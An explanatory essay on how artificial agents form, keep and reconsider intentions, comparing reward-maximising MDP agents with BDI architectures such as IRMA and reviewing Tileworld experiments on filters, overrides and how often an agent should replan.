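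Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the cost towards a separate quantity, which is how much more the current extended action is worth than the best alternative, or zero if it isn't worth more. In a simulated pinball game, their program succeeded in 52% of its first ten episodes after the target moved, compared with 18% for a program with a fixed cost.

This is a weaker kind of commitment than Bratman's. The target cost is positive only while the current course is the best one, so it never keeps the program on a course that the program estimates to be worse than another. In the corridor, the cost would fall to zero after the gust and the agent would turn round, unlike most people in the restaurant game. The pinball result is good evidence for a cost that disappears when the current plan stops being the best, but not for keeping a plan after that point.

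### Giving a reward maximiser an intention

In the corridor, a designer could make a reward maximiser keep to its choice by storing the chosen restaurant as g. More generally, a committed agent's policy depends on a stored intention g as well as on the state:

π(a | s, g)

After the gust in the corridor, an agent with g = west steps west and an agent with g = east steps east, although both are in the same cell. Sutton and colleagues make the same point about extended actions, where the agent's behaviour depends on which extended action it is following as well as on the state.

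The agent also needs a rule for updating g. Harb and colleagues treat the state and the current extended action together as one larger state. If the extended action stands for the intention, then on arriving in state s′ the agent has intention g′ with probability

P(g′ | s′, g) = (1 − β(s′, g)) · 1[g′ = g] + β(s′, g) · μ(g′ | s′)

The term 1[g′ = g] is 1 if the intention stays the same and 0 otherwise. With probability 1 − β, the agent keeps its intention. With probability β, it reconsiders and chooses an intention using the higher-level policy μ. It may choose the same intention again, so reconsidering a plan is different from changing it. The larger state contains everything that matters for the next step, so the usual methods for solving MDPs still work.

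As in the corridor, a reward maximiser commits more strongly when the penalty c for changing g is larger. With a very large c, it behaves like a bold agent, which finishes its plan before reconsidering. Harb and colleagues suggest that the margin this penalty creates can also correct for errors in the value estimates.

In the example of the line with two goals, suppose the agent can misjudge the difference between the two distances by up to 5 steps. After its first step, the chosen goal is 2 steps nearer than the other, so the other can look at most 3 steps nearer. With c at 3, the agent doesn't turn round. The true difference grows with every step, so the agent arrives in 10 steps despite its poor estimates. With c at 0, it could turn back several times before the true difference exceeded its errors.

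Storing an intention lets a reward function express some preferences that it couldn't express using the ordinary state alone. Imagine a robot that passes two pillars in turn, each on the left or the right. The designer doesn't mind which side it takes, as long as it takes the same side both times. If the state records only which pillar the robot has reached, no reward function will produce exactly this preference. For left-left to beat left-right, going left must earn more at the second pillar, but for right-right to beat right-left, going right must earn more there. These can't both be true. If the robot stores its first choice as g, the designer can reward it for matching g at the second pillar.

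Abel and Ho report a general result of this kind. Suppose a designer divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For some divisions, no reward that depends only on the present state gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. In the pillars case, adding memory removes the problem.

With enough memory, though, it is almost too easy to describe an agent as a reward maximiser. Any deterministic rule that picks an action from s and g maximises reward if the agent gets 1 point whenever it follows the rule and 0 points otherwise. This is true for an agent that walks in circles as well as for one that commits sensibly. We therefore learn very little about how a committed agent works, or why it is built that way, from the fact that some reward function would produce its behaviour.

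### Translating between intentions and policies

In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons (2006) worked out how to translate each framework into the other. They define an intention as a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and an intention-plan as a sequence of actions for reaching that state.

We can derive an intention from a policy by following the policy from the agent's present state, assuming that every action has its most likely outcome, and stopping at the first state that is better than its neighbours. That state is the intention, and the actions leading to it are the plan. From cell 1 in the corridor, a maximiser's policy leads four steps east, so the intention is to be at the east restaurant. Simari and Parsons prove that a BDI agent's plans agree with the best policy if the agent always chooses the best intention and the best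 plan for it. They extend this result to worlds where actions have uncertain outcomes and worlds the agent can't fully observe.

The other direction starts from a plan. Suppose the agent intends to pass through three states, the last of which is its goal. Simari and Parsons give these states the values 1, 2 and 3, and every other state 0. They use value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, to fill in the remaining values. The resulting policy follows the plan. If something pushes the agent off the path before the calculation is finished, the agent tries to return by the shortest route, and further rounds of calculation improve on this.

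The translation has several limits, most of which Simari and Parsons acknowledge. The proofs require the agent to pick the best intention before working out how hard each one is to achieve. Simari and Parsons see this as the reason BDI agents struggle to act optimally in practice. The proofs also assume that both agents consider equally good states in the same order. In the corridor, both agents therefore break the tie the same way, so the translation leaves out the case where an intention could add the most.

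A policy made from the agent's plans may also stop being valid if the agent changes its intention. Simari and Parsons suggest working out what the agent would intend in every possible state and combining the results into one policy, but this takes at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly. The combined policy also gives each state a single action, so without the stored g it can't represent two agents that are in the same cell with different intentions.

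Simari and Parsons describe the mappings as mainly of theoretical value, but making a policy from plans could help in a world that is too large to solve exactly. In *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, they report that the MDP agent consistently did better than the BDI agent in small versions of a test world called TileWorld, but this advantage didn't hold in large ones.

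### Is an intention just part of a richer reward?

On one reading, a stored intention is only a way to implement a reward function with a larger state and a switching cost. An observer who knows the policy then doesn't need to look for an intention inside the agent. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take a similar approach to machine-learned agents, whose code contains no explicit intentions to read off. They ask how close the agent's policy comes to the best policy for bringing about some event:

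ρ = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

P is the probability that the agent's policy leads to the event, and Pmax and Pmin are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy under comparison could achieve. Suppose a car could have made the probability of hitting a pedestrian as high as 90% or as low as 10%, and its actual policy made it 70%. Then ρ is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. Whether that counts as evidence of intention depends on a threshold the analyst sets. If Pmax and Pmin are close together, the car had little influence on the outcome, and the evidence is weak whether ρ is high or low.

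This measure is useful for investigating an accident, but it can't identify what the agent was aiming at. An agent walking to the west restaurant makes it as likely as possible that it will reach both the restaurant and the cell two steps before the door, so its ρ is 1 for each. Cano Córdoba and colleagues speak only of "evidence of intentional behavior", and the corridor example justifies that caution. Their basic definitions also assume a policy without memory, so they don't cover an agent that acts on a stored choice.

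On the other reading, an intention is a distinct representation that is worth having even when a reward could produce the same behaviour. Abel and Ho give the best recent support for this. They compare goals to sentences, which can have different forms but the same meaning. The form of a goal is how the agent represents it, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it stands for. For example, someone who wants to eat out less could instead aim to cook at home more. The two goals lead to much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for, because thinking of one dish to cook is an easier start than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

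*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* supports a similar point about planning. Planning with whole walks to doorways helped the agent find its values faster, even though the best route needed only single steps. *Rational decision-making in resource-bounded agents* argues that a realistic agent should choose its actions by choosing plans that contain them. It also argues that such an agent can't aim for the best plan or compare plans simply by their expected values. If that is right, the reward maximiser is a poor model even of what a limited agent should aim for.

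Abel and Ho treat reward in standard reinforcement learning as one language for expressing goals, with the advantage that it can be calculated with efficiently. They don't claim that goals and rewards are always different. Their argument is about which representation is useful for which purpose, and they present no experiment comparing an agent with stored intentions to one without.

Using rewards to imitate an intention can also cause problems that storing a goal avoids. Suppose a designer wants the agent to stick to the west restaurant and gives it 3 points for each step west, minus the usual 1 point per step. Stepping east and then west again earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so without discounting the agent earns more by going back and forth for ever than by arriving. Abel and Ho discuss the standard solution, which is to take away points for moving backwards so that they exactly cancel the gain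 from such loops. But a bonus that cancels out like this doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the designer still needs something like g and c to make a reward maximiser keep going west after the gust.

Whether c belongs in the reward depends on where it comes from. If choosing again really uses computing time worth c points, an agent that subtracts c is still an ordinary maximiser, since it is counting a real loss. If the designer adds c only to make the agent stick to its plans, c doesn't represent a real loss, and tuning it to maximise the total would remove it, as Ammoura and colleagues found. In that case it is more informative to say that the agent has an intention, and to specify what would make it reconsider.

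## How does an intention filter out conflicting goals, and what reopens the choice?

An agent that has formed an intention can rule out most rival goals by checking whether they conflict with what it already plans to do, which takes little computation. A second check, the override, keeps a conflicting option under consideration if it meets conditions the designer has chosen. Bratman and colleagues set out this design in 1988, and it later became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture).

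### How IRMA works

IRMA stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, its plans and a plan library. The library contains recipes, such as how to replace a part or get to a bookstore. A recipe becomes a plan only when the agent intends to carry it out.

Bratman and colleagues' main example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has several jobs to do, and the first is to fix a faulty video display. Its reasoning works like this:

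1. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to complete plans that still lack steps. Rosie intends to fix the display, so the reasoner proposes replacing the picture tube, since tubes often burn out. It can do this work at any time until the plan is about to fail for lack of a step, and then it must.
2. The opportunity analyser proposes options that don't come from any existing plan. It responds to changes in the world, including both chances to satisfy a desire and threats to avoid.
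3. The compatibility filter compares each proposed option with the agent's plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation.
4. The override checks the same options at the same time. If an incompatible option meets one of its conditions, that option goes to deliberation too, and the intention it conflicts with is open again.
5. Deliberation weighs the competing options and turns the winner into an intention. This becomes part of the agent's plans, so it affects what the filter lets through next.

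Rosie's other jobs stay on its list during the repair. The filter only stops the robot from spending time on them when they would interfere with the repair. An agent can also assume it will carry out its existing plans when it makes further ones. For example, someone who plans to attend a meeting can arrange the rest of the day around it.

The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation, but a full check against everything the agent plans and believes might take too long. Bratman and colleagues suggest rougher checks, such as whether two actions overlap in time and place. Suppose Rosie plans to work on the display from 10:00 to 11:00. A filter that compares only times would reject a job at 10:30 and pass one at 11:15.

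Such a filter makes mistakes. It might pass a job that starts at 11:01 in a building ten minutes away. Bratman and colleagues call a filter "leaky" if it lets through incompatible options like this one. A "clogged" filter blocks compatible ones, such as restarting another machine over the network at 10:30 while Rosie waits for the display to warm up.

### When can an agent give up an intention?

An agent also has to respond when a plan stops being possible. If Rosie learns there are no replacement tubes, the larger plan to fix the display no longer has a means, so the means-end reasoner looks for another. If the abandoned plan wasn't a means to anything else, the agent may still have the desire behind it, which can lead to a new plan when an opportunity comes up. Bratman and colleagues leave open how an agent should monitor its plans.

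In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque describe how committed an agent is by giving exact rules for when it can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal, which an agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. Creel (2005) examines this notion in detail in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*. Cohen and Levesque define intention as a kind of persistent goal, so intention isn't a basic mental state in their theory. They also allow a weaker commitment that depends on a further condition, as when someone intends to bake a cake only as long as they believe that the party is going ahead.

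Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as just as basic as belief and goal. In their logic, goals are desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent with each other and that it believes it can achieve. They distinguish three kinds of commitment:

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention to bring about φ until | Formally |
|---|---|---|
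| Blind | it believes φ is true | BEL(φ) |
| Single-minded | it believes φ is true, or no longer believes φ is possible | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes φ is true, or no longer has φ as a goal | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(E◇φ) |

E◇φ means that φ comes true eventually in at least one possible future. If A means "in every possible future" and U means "until", the full rule for single-minded commitment is

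INTEND(A◇φ) → A[ INTEND(A◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(E◇φ)) ]

Suppose the agent in the corridor is on its way to the west restaurant when the restaurant closes for good. A single-minded agent drops its intention once it stops believing that it can eat there. A blindly committed agent can't stop believing this, because another of Rao and Georgeff's axioms lets an agent intend only what it believes it can achieve. If the restaurant stays open but the agent no longer likes the food, an open-minded agent can drop both the goal and the intention, while a single-minded agent has to keep both for as long as it believes that it can eat there.

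An agent can also commit differently to its ends and its means. Rao and Georgeff describe one that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. If Rosie worked this way, it could abandon the repair. But once it had chosen to replace the tube, it wouldn't reconsider even if it found an easier way to fix the display.

Both theories have trouble explaining how commitment leads to success. Cohen and Levesque prove that persistent goals come true under certain conditions. According to Creel, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that their theorem implies this even if the agent doesn't try to achieve the goal. Rao and Georgeff admit that their first theorems have a similar weakness. They assume that an agent eventually drops every intention, and a blindly committed agent can drop one only by believing it has succeeded. Such an agent must therefore eventually believe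 it has succeeded, whether or not it acts on the intention. They then prove a more useful version for single-minded agents that do only what they intend and don't lose relevant beliefs.

Singh also found that Cohen and Levesque's agents can't maintain several intentions, which would be a serious problem for an agent with several goals. They can't intend to repeat something they have just done either, because a persistent goal has to be something the agent believes is not yet true. In the corridor, an agent that had just stepped west couldn't intend to step west again. To avoid these problems, Creel proposes new definitions that combine the agent's commitment with its expectations.

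None of these rules specifies when a better rival goal should reopen the choice. After the gust, a single-minded agent keeps walking west because it can still reach the restaurant, and it would keep going even if a restaurant worth 100 points opened right beside it. An open-minded agent could turn round if it dropped the west restaurant as a goal, but its rule doesn't specify what should make it do so. IRMA leaves such cases to the override.

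### Why must the override sometimes be wrong?

The designer can include any condition in an override, such as a much cheaper repair, a fire alarm or an instruction from a person. If the conditions are too broad, the agent keeps reconsidering and its plans save little work, but if they are too narrow, it misses important changes.

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override, and bold when it doesn't. An agent that is cautious on every occasion reconsiders at every step, and one that is bold on every occasion finishes its plan first. They use Rosie to show that either can be a mistake. The robot arrives with a replacement tube and makes one of these discoveries:

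| What Rosie finds | Does the override fire? | Would deliberation change the plan? | Would deliberation be worth its cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contrast on the display is off, so turning it up fixes the fault | Yes | Yes | Yes | Caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, which is slightly better than replacing it but takes a lot of thought to establish | Yes | Yes | No | Caution doesn't pay |
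| The old tube is repairable but would probably fail again soon | Yes | No | No | Caution doesn't pay |
| There is a spare tube on site, but it is worse than the one Rosie brought | No | No | No | Boldness pays |
| The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two is easy | No | Yes | Yes | Boldness doesn't pay |
| The spare is slightly better, but comparing the two would take time from important work | No | Yes | No | Boldness pays |

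If an option is compatible with the plan, deliberation considers it as usual and the override makes no difference.

Rosie is sometimes right to install a slightly worse tube, because finding out which was better would have taken more effort than the difference was worth. We therefore can't call an agent badly designed for missing a better option without knowing how much effort it would have taken to find it.

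An ideal override would fire only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change. Bratman and colleagues point out that an agent with such an override might as well take the new option whenever the override fires, without deliberating. Cariani makes a similar argument about computation. If the override took as much computation as deliberation, the agent could simply deliberate about everything. If it took little computation and picked only options that deliberation would choose, deliberation would add nothing. So an override that works alongside deliberation has to take less computation than deliberation and sometimes fire when deliberating won't lead to a worthwhile change.

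This argument is only about false alarms. A designer could avoid most of them with an override that fires only in extreme cases, but the agent would then miss more good options. Even with a perfect override, the agent would still need to deliberate, because it has to choose between options that fit its plans.

We can work out roughly when an override is worth having. Suppose it costs D points' worth of time to deliberate about an option and t to run the override. The override fires for a fraction f of the incompatible options. It wrongly blocks a fraction m of them, and each of these would have gained the agent G points on average. An agent that deliberates about every option pays D each time. An agent with an override pays t + fD and misses gains of mG, so it does better if

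(1 − f)D > t + mG

For example, suppose f = 0.1, t = 0.05, m = 0.05 and G = 4, so the right-hand side is 0.25. If D = 1, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the override saves 0.65 points per option. If D = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.18, which is below 0.25, so the agent should deliberate about everything.

In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) accept that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is very simple. Cariani doubts that most planning is this simple, giving the example of deciding when to change the subject in a conversation. The possibilities are so open-ended that an agent can't rely on computing power alone to compare them all.

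The right override also depends on what is at stake. If tubes are expensive, Rosie may do well to reconsider whenever it finds another way to do the repair, even though this will sometimes waste time. If spare tubes hardly differ, it may be better to ignore the alternatives. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making reconsideration less likely after too much fruitless deliberation and more likely after too many missed opportunities.

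Bratman, whom Cariani quotes, judges reconsideration without reflection by whether it comes from general habits that are reasonable for the agent to have. We judge these habits broadly by their consequences. Unlike blind or single-minded commitment, this standard lets an agent respond to a better option, and it explains why one bad result needn't mean the agent was irrational. But a programmer still has to decide what the habits are.

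### A worked example in Tileworld

Pollack and Ringuette built a simulated world called Tileworld to study choices like this. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and pushes tiles into holes. When it fills a hole, it gets the hole's score, and the hole and its tiles disappear. New holes appear at random. The agent's task is an abstract version of delivering messages around an office, as a robot might. Researchers can adjust both the agent and the world, since Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend largely on the kind of world the agent was in.

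The agent commits to filling one hole and then has to decide whether to go for a new one instead. In the simplest version of deliberation, it picks the hole with the highest score. In a more sophisticated version, it estimates the value of each hole h:

value(h) = score(h) / [ dist(a, h) + Σᵢ 2 · dist(h, tᵢ) ]

Here a is the agent's position and the tᵢ are the tiles needed to fill the hole. The denominator is roughly the number of steps the agent takes if it walks to the hole and then goes out to each tile and back, so the value is in points per step.

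The override uses only the scores. It fires if

score(new hole) − score(current hole) > v

where v is a threshold set by the designer. Suppose v is 3 and every hole needs one tile. The agent is on its way to a hole worth 8 points when two others appear:

| Hole | Score | Steps from agent to hole | Steps from hole to tile | Value | Does the override fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 8 | 4 | 1 | 8/6 = 1.33 | |
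| Large, distant | 12 | 10 | 4 | 12/18 = 0.67 | Yes, 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Small, nearby | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6/3 = 2.00 | No, 6 − 8 = −2 |

The agent wastes time deliberating about the large hole, which it then rejects. It filters out the small hole, although that hole has the highest value of the three. This mistake may cause only a delay, since the agent can fill the small hole next if it is still there.

Changing the threshold v wouldn't solve the problem. For the small hole to get through, v would have to be below −2, and then the large hole would get through as well. The override can't rank the two holes correctly because it doesn't take distance into account. With v at minus infinity, every hole gets through and the agent is fully cautious.

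The filter is redundant in this small example, as Pollack and Ringuette's concession implies, because the agent could calculate all three values almost instantly. The override would be more useful if the agent had to search for a long time to find a path around the obstacles to each hole but could still see the scores at once.

### Which comparisons are cheap enough?

Cariani objects that a test based on scores is too specific to Tileworld, and may fail even there if the agent has a different aim. Suppose the agent has 95 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible. It is heading for a distant 10-point hole when a 5-point hole appears beside the agent. Filling the 5-point hole would get the agent to 100 sooner, but the override ignores that hole because its score is lower.

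A more general test would compare how desirable the two options are overall. If D(o) is the overall desirability of option o, the override would fire if

D(alternative) − D(current) > τ

Cariani has two objections to this. The smaller one is that a difference in desirability means nothing without a scale, just as a difference of 10 degrees means nothing until we know whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A designer can deal with this by choosing τ to suit the scale. The more serious objection is that working out overall desirability is probably what deliberation does, so the override would take almost as much work as the deliberation it is meant to save. In the Tileworld example, a test with τ at 0.5 would correctly let in the small hole and keep out the large one, but only because the agent had already calculated all three values.

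Another approach is to estimate whether deliberation is worthwhile. Cariani discusses a Tileworld agent by Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons that divides its average distance from all locations on the board by its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent keeps its intention if the result is larger than its distance to the hole it intends to fill. If the average distance is 6 and its hole is 4 steps away, it carries on after one new hole, since 6/1 is more than 4, but reconsiders after two, since 6/2 is less than 4.

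This rule takes little computation, but it ignores the holes' values and how close the new holes are. Cariani also doubts that it estimates the value of deliberation, and thinks it could equally well be described as a simple test of a few noticeable features of the world. His own proposal makes such tests explicit and lets the designer choose features that suit the task.

Cariani calls the factors that make an option desirable its determinants. In Tileworld, they include a hole's score and its distance. The override should check only known determinants, which are those the agent knows, or can estimate reliably, at almost no cost. It should reopen the choice when a rival is much better than the current intention on at least one of them. The formal version is

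override options = { o ∉ live options : for some n, dₙ(o) − dₙ(A(Q(o))) > τ(dₙ) }

The parts of this definition are as follows:

- dₙ(o) is how well option o does on known determinant n, and τ(dₙ) is the threshold for that determinant.
- Q(o) is the question that o answers, such as "Which hole should I fill now?"
- A(Q(o)) is the answer to that question in the agent's current plans.
- Live options are those that would provide something a current intention still needs. If the agent intends to cook pasta but has none, buying pasta is a live option and doesn't need the override.

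Pollack and Ringuette's test is a special case in which score is the only determinant. In the worked example, suppose the designer adds job length as a second determinant, with a threshold of 2 steps. The current job takes 6 steps and the small hole takes 3. Switching would save 3 steps, so the override fires and deliberation chooses the small hole. This corrects the more serious error, which was missing the small hole. The lesser error remains, because the large hole still passes the filter on its score and deliberation still rejects it.

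Some agents may not have a convenient list of the factors that determine overall desirability. Cariani suggests that such an agent could have a rough model of its own preferences as well as the preferences themselves. The override would use the rough model, while the agent would deliberate using its real preferences. He takes the idea from research on explaining machine-learning systems, where a second program estimates which factors influenced the first. If the rough model is wrong about these factors, the override will monitor the wrong ones.

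The proposal can also rule out an option that is moderately better in several ways. Suppose a hole worth 11 points appears 2 steps away, with a tile 1 step from it. It is worth 3 points more than the current hole and takes 2 fewer steps to fill. Neither difference exceeds its threshold, so the agent filters the hole out. Yet its value is 11/4 = 2.75, about twice the current hole's and higher than that of the small hole that passed the filter.

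Lower thresholds would catch this hole but cause more false alarms. A hole worth only 1 point already triggers the override if it is as close as the small one. False alarms also become more likely as the number of determinants grows. If each of ten determinants has an independent 5% chance of firing for a poor option, the chance that at least one fires is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding up several determinants before comparing options would help with both kinds of error, but the more complete the sum, the closer it comes to the overall comparison that Cariani wants to avoid.

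The proposal also depends on how the designer divides choices into questions. If the agent's plans don't answer a question, no option that answers it can trigger the override. Cariani expects ordinary deliberation to deal with new questions as they become relevant. But suppose a machine down the corridor starts to smoke while Rosie is replacing the tube. Rosie has no plan for fires, and putting one out neither answers "How should I fix the display?" nor helps with the repair. It therefore isn't a live option, and the formal definition keeps it out of deliberation. If the question is instead "What should I do now?", putting out the fire is a rival to the repair and can trigger the override because it is much better for safety.

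Cariani argues that the proposal meets requirements that the alternatives don't, and he calls for simulations to compare them. A designer who can add determinants and adjust their thresholds after seeing where the agent went wrong could make the rule fit almost any set of cases. In a convincing test, the designer would fix the determinants and thresholds before seeing the worlds in which the agent is tested.

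## How often should an agent reconsider its plan?

An agent should reconsider its plan more often when its world changes faster, when a better plan would help it more, and when reconsidering takes less time or computation. These factors can conflict, because in a world that changes very fast, a better option may disappear before the agent can reach it. Computer scientists began to measure the trade-off in the early 1990s with simulated agents that filled holes on a grid. The trade-off matters again for language models, which can rewrite their plans at every step.

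### A rule for reconsidering

Suppose an agent checked its plan a few steps ago and found nothing better. Whether it should check again depends on three numbers:

- p, the chance that the plan has become inferior since then;
- G, the points the agent would gain on average by changing an inferior plan;
- D, the cost of thinking, in points.

If the agent reconsiders, it expects to gain pG and it pays D. It should therefore reconsider when

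pG > D

If thinking uses no time or other resources, D is 0 and any chance of a gain justifies reconsidering. This is why a perfect reward maximiser never needs to commit to a plan.

Suppose G is 4 and D is 0.5, so the agent should reconsider once p is above 0.125. In a slow world, where the plan has a 1% chance of becoming inferior at each step, p is 1 − 0.99ᵏ after k steps and passes 0.125 at the 14th step. In a fast world, where the chance is 20%, the agent should reconsider after every step.

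But in a fast world, good options also tend to disappear quickly. If the better goal is five steps away and has a 15% chance of vanishing at each step, it will still be there only 44% of the time, and G falls from 4 to about 1.8. The agent may also lose more by thinking, because it misses other chances while it thinks.

| World | Chance per step that the plan becomes inferior | G | D | Steps before reconsidering |
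|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1% | 4 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Fast, options last | 20% | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fast, options disappear | 20% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Fast, options disappear and thinking costs more | 20% | 1.8 | 1 | 4 |

The rule judges one check at a time. A designer who wants a fixed schedule has to balance the cost of all the checks against the time the agent spends on out-of-date plans. Suppose the agent reconsiders every k steps, each step brings a chance λ that the plan becomes inferior, and each step on an inferior plan loses g points. Thinking then costs D/k per step. The plan is inferior for a fraction of about λk/2 of the steps, as long as λk is small, so delay costs about gλk/2 per step. The total is lowest when

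k = √(2D / gλ)

If D is 0.5 and g is 0.4, the agent should reconsider about every 16 steps when λ is 1% and about every 8 steps when λ is 4%, so it needs to check only twice as often when the world changes four times as fast.

Both formulas assume that the agent knows how likely it is that its plan has gone wrong, which can be hard to judge. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to find its way from home to food every day. The food and the barriers may move overnight, and the agent is unsure of its own location. Its map may be wrong before it starts to plan, and it may not notice a change that should make it reconsider.

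Some failures are much easier to detect. *Practical Reasoning Agents* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013) builds up a program that tests after every action whether its remaining steps would still achieve its goal. The program has a single-minded commitment to that goal, and if the steps would no longer achieve it, the program plans new ones. An agent like this reacts at once when p is close to 1, without weighing all its goals at every step.

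### What the Tileworld experiments found

The first measurements came from Tileworld, the simulated grid where an agent scores points by filling holes with tiles. They are now mainly of historical interest, since the agents were simple programs with one hand-written way of deliberating. They are still useful because the researchers could vary how fast the world changed independently of how strongly the agent committed to its plan.

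Pollack and Ringuette reported only initial experiments in 1990, and their simulated world was a poor test of deliberation. Every goal was to fill a hole, and a hole gave the same score however the agent filled it. Pollack later wrote that this left the agent very little to deliberate about, which made it difficult to study the benefits and drawbacks of thinking longer.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare agents that reconsidered on different schedules. The cautious agent deliberated at every clock tick, an intermediate agent deliberated after a fixed number of ticks, and the bold agent waited until it had finished its current intention. According to Cariani's summary, the bold agent did best when the world changed slowly, because it wasted no time reconsidering, and the cautious agent did best when the world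 changed very fast.

Georgeff, one of the experimenters, gives a different impression in a later paper with Pell and colleagues, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*. He describes a graph from a simulated robot that collected points on a grid. Here the "bold" robot commits to its plans but replans at crucial times, while the cautious one replans at every change. He compares both with conventional software that never replans, which beats the cautious robot in a slow world but quickly gets worse as the world speeds up. He concludes that an agent should commit to its plans and reconsider them at crucial moments.

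The two accounts use "bold" for different agents. An agent that keeps walking towards a hole that has vanished will do badly in a world that changes quickly, but one that drops the plan when the hole vanishes avoids most of that loss. The first agent's failure is a reason to notice when a plan has become impossible, but not to weigh every goal at every step.

Georgeff also writes that, under classical decision theory, an agent should replan whenever the world changes. That is true only if the theory leaves out the time and computation that thinking takes.

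The largest of these experiments is Pollack's, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*. She used an enlarged Tileworld where the agent had several kinds of goal: filling holes, building stockpiles of tiles and fetching fuel. It burned fuel faster the more tiles it carried. It earned more for filling a hole with tiles that matched the hole's shape, so some ways of reaching the same goal were now better than others.

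The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, and the least committed one stopped to consider every change it noticed. Each combination had 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

The more committed agents tended to score higher. Pollack compared the two extremes with a t-test, which measures how large a difference is relative to the variation between trials:

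| Rate of change | t for the most committed agent's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 2.3 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The advantage wasn't statistically significant in the slowest or the fastest world. In the slowest, scores varied a lot because the agent sometimes had time for every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack describes the difference between the agents as "not enormous". In her graphs, it is at most about 0.11 on a normalised scale, where the agents' scores reached roughly 0.65.

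Pollack attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. When the world speeds up, the agent has more options to consider and less time to consider them, so it benefits more from ignoring some of them. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so each missed opportunity matters more. In her experiment, missed opportunities reduced the advantage of commitment but never turned it into a disadvantage.

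This conflicts with the finding that cautious agents do best in very fast worlds, perhaps because the agents were designed differently. Pollack's agent used a filter with an override, so even a strongly committed agent could respond to an important change, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered on a fixed schedule. Cariani similarly expects filters to do strictly better than schedules, because how much the world has changed matters more than how much time has passed. But Pollack's study didn't compare the two methods directly, so it can't show how much the override contributed.

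In her results, more commitment stopped helping beyond a certain point. The lines for the 14 levels of commitment also crossed in places, so the most committed agent wasn't necessarily the best at every speed.

### Deciding whether to think

A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose a good schedule in advance. One solution is to let the agent decide as it goes along whether to deliberate. This builds on Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's idea of treating deliberation as an action and comparing its value with that of a default action. For a committed agent, the default is to carry on with its plan.

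In *Robots with the Best of Intentions*, Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues (1999) count an agent as optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so would change its intentions. They illustrate their design with a simulated robot, Milou, that has to collect a potato crisp from each of two rooms, A and B, and take both to a laboratory. A navigation program steers the robot and keeps a score between 0 and 1 for how achievable the current goal is.

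Milou sets off for room A and finds the main door shut, so the score drops to 0. The navigation program finds another way in through a cluttered corridor, but this route scores only 0.2. The low score makes Milou deliberate, and it decides to visit room B first. When it returns, the door to A is still shut and the score drops again. Milou reconsiders, but it has no other room left to visit, so it takes the corridor.

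By the strict standard, Milou was right to deliberate the first time but wrong the second time, because the second deliberation changed nothing. The standard also leaves out how much a change improves the plan. An agent that spends an hour finding a route one second shorter meets the standard because its intention changed, but it would have done better not to deliberate. The rule pG > D avoids this mistake because it includes both the size of the gain and what the agent loses by deliberating.

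Milou also reconsiders only when something goes wrong or it reaches a goal. Parsons and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't recognise new opportunities, such as an open door that offers a shortcut.

The Tileworld agent by Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons does respond to opportunities. It divides its average distance from all locations on the board by the estimated number of new holes. We can read the result as a rough guess at the distance to the nearest new hole. The agent reconsiders if the hole it is already heading for is further away than that.

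On a board of 21 by 21 cells, the average distance to a cell is about 10.5 steps from the centre and 20 from a corner. Suppose two holes have appeared and the agent's own hole is 8 steps away. The agent reconsiders if it is in the centre, because 10.5/2 (about 5.2) is less than 8, but carries on if it is in a corner, because 20/2 (10) is more than 8. This is sensible because a new hole is likely to be further from an agent in the corner.

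The guess gets worse as more holes appear. After four new holes, an agent in the centre estimates a distance of 10.5/4, or about 2.6 steps, but on an open board the nearest of four randomly placed holes is about 6 steps away on average. If the agent's own hole is 4 steps away, it will reconsider even though it will usually find nothing closer.

Cariani regards this as a basic test of a few features of Tileworld. He adds that the most informative features might change during a single run, so no rule this specific can be quite right. He thinks the agent reasons about its own reasoning only in a sense so weak that every method of reconsideration would qualify.

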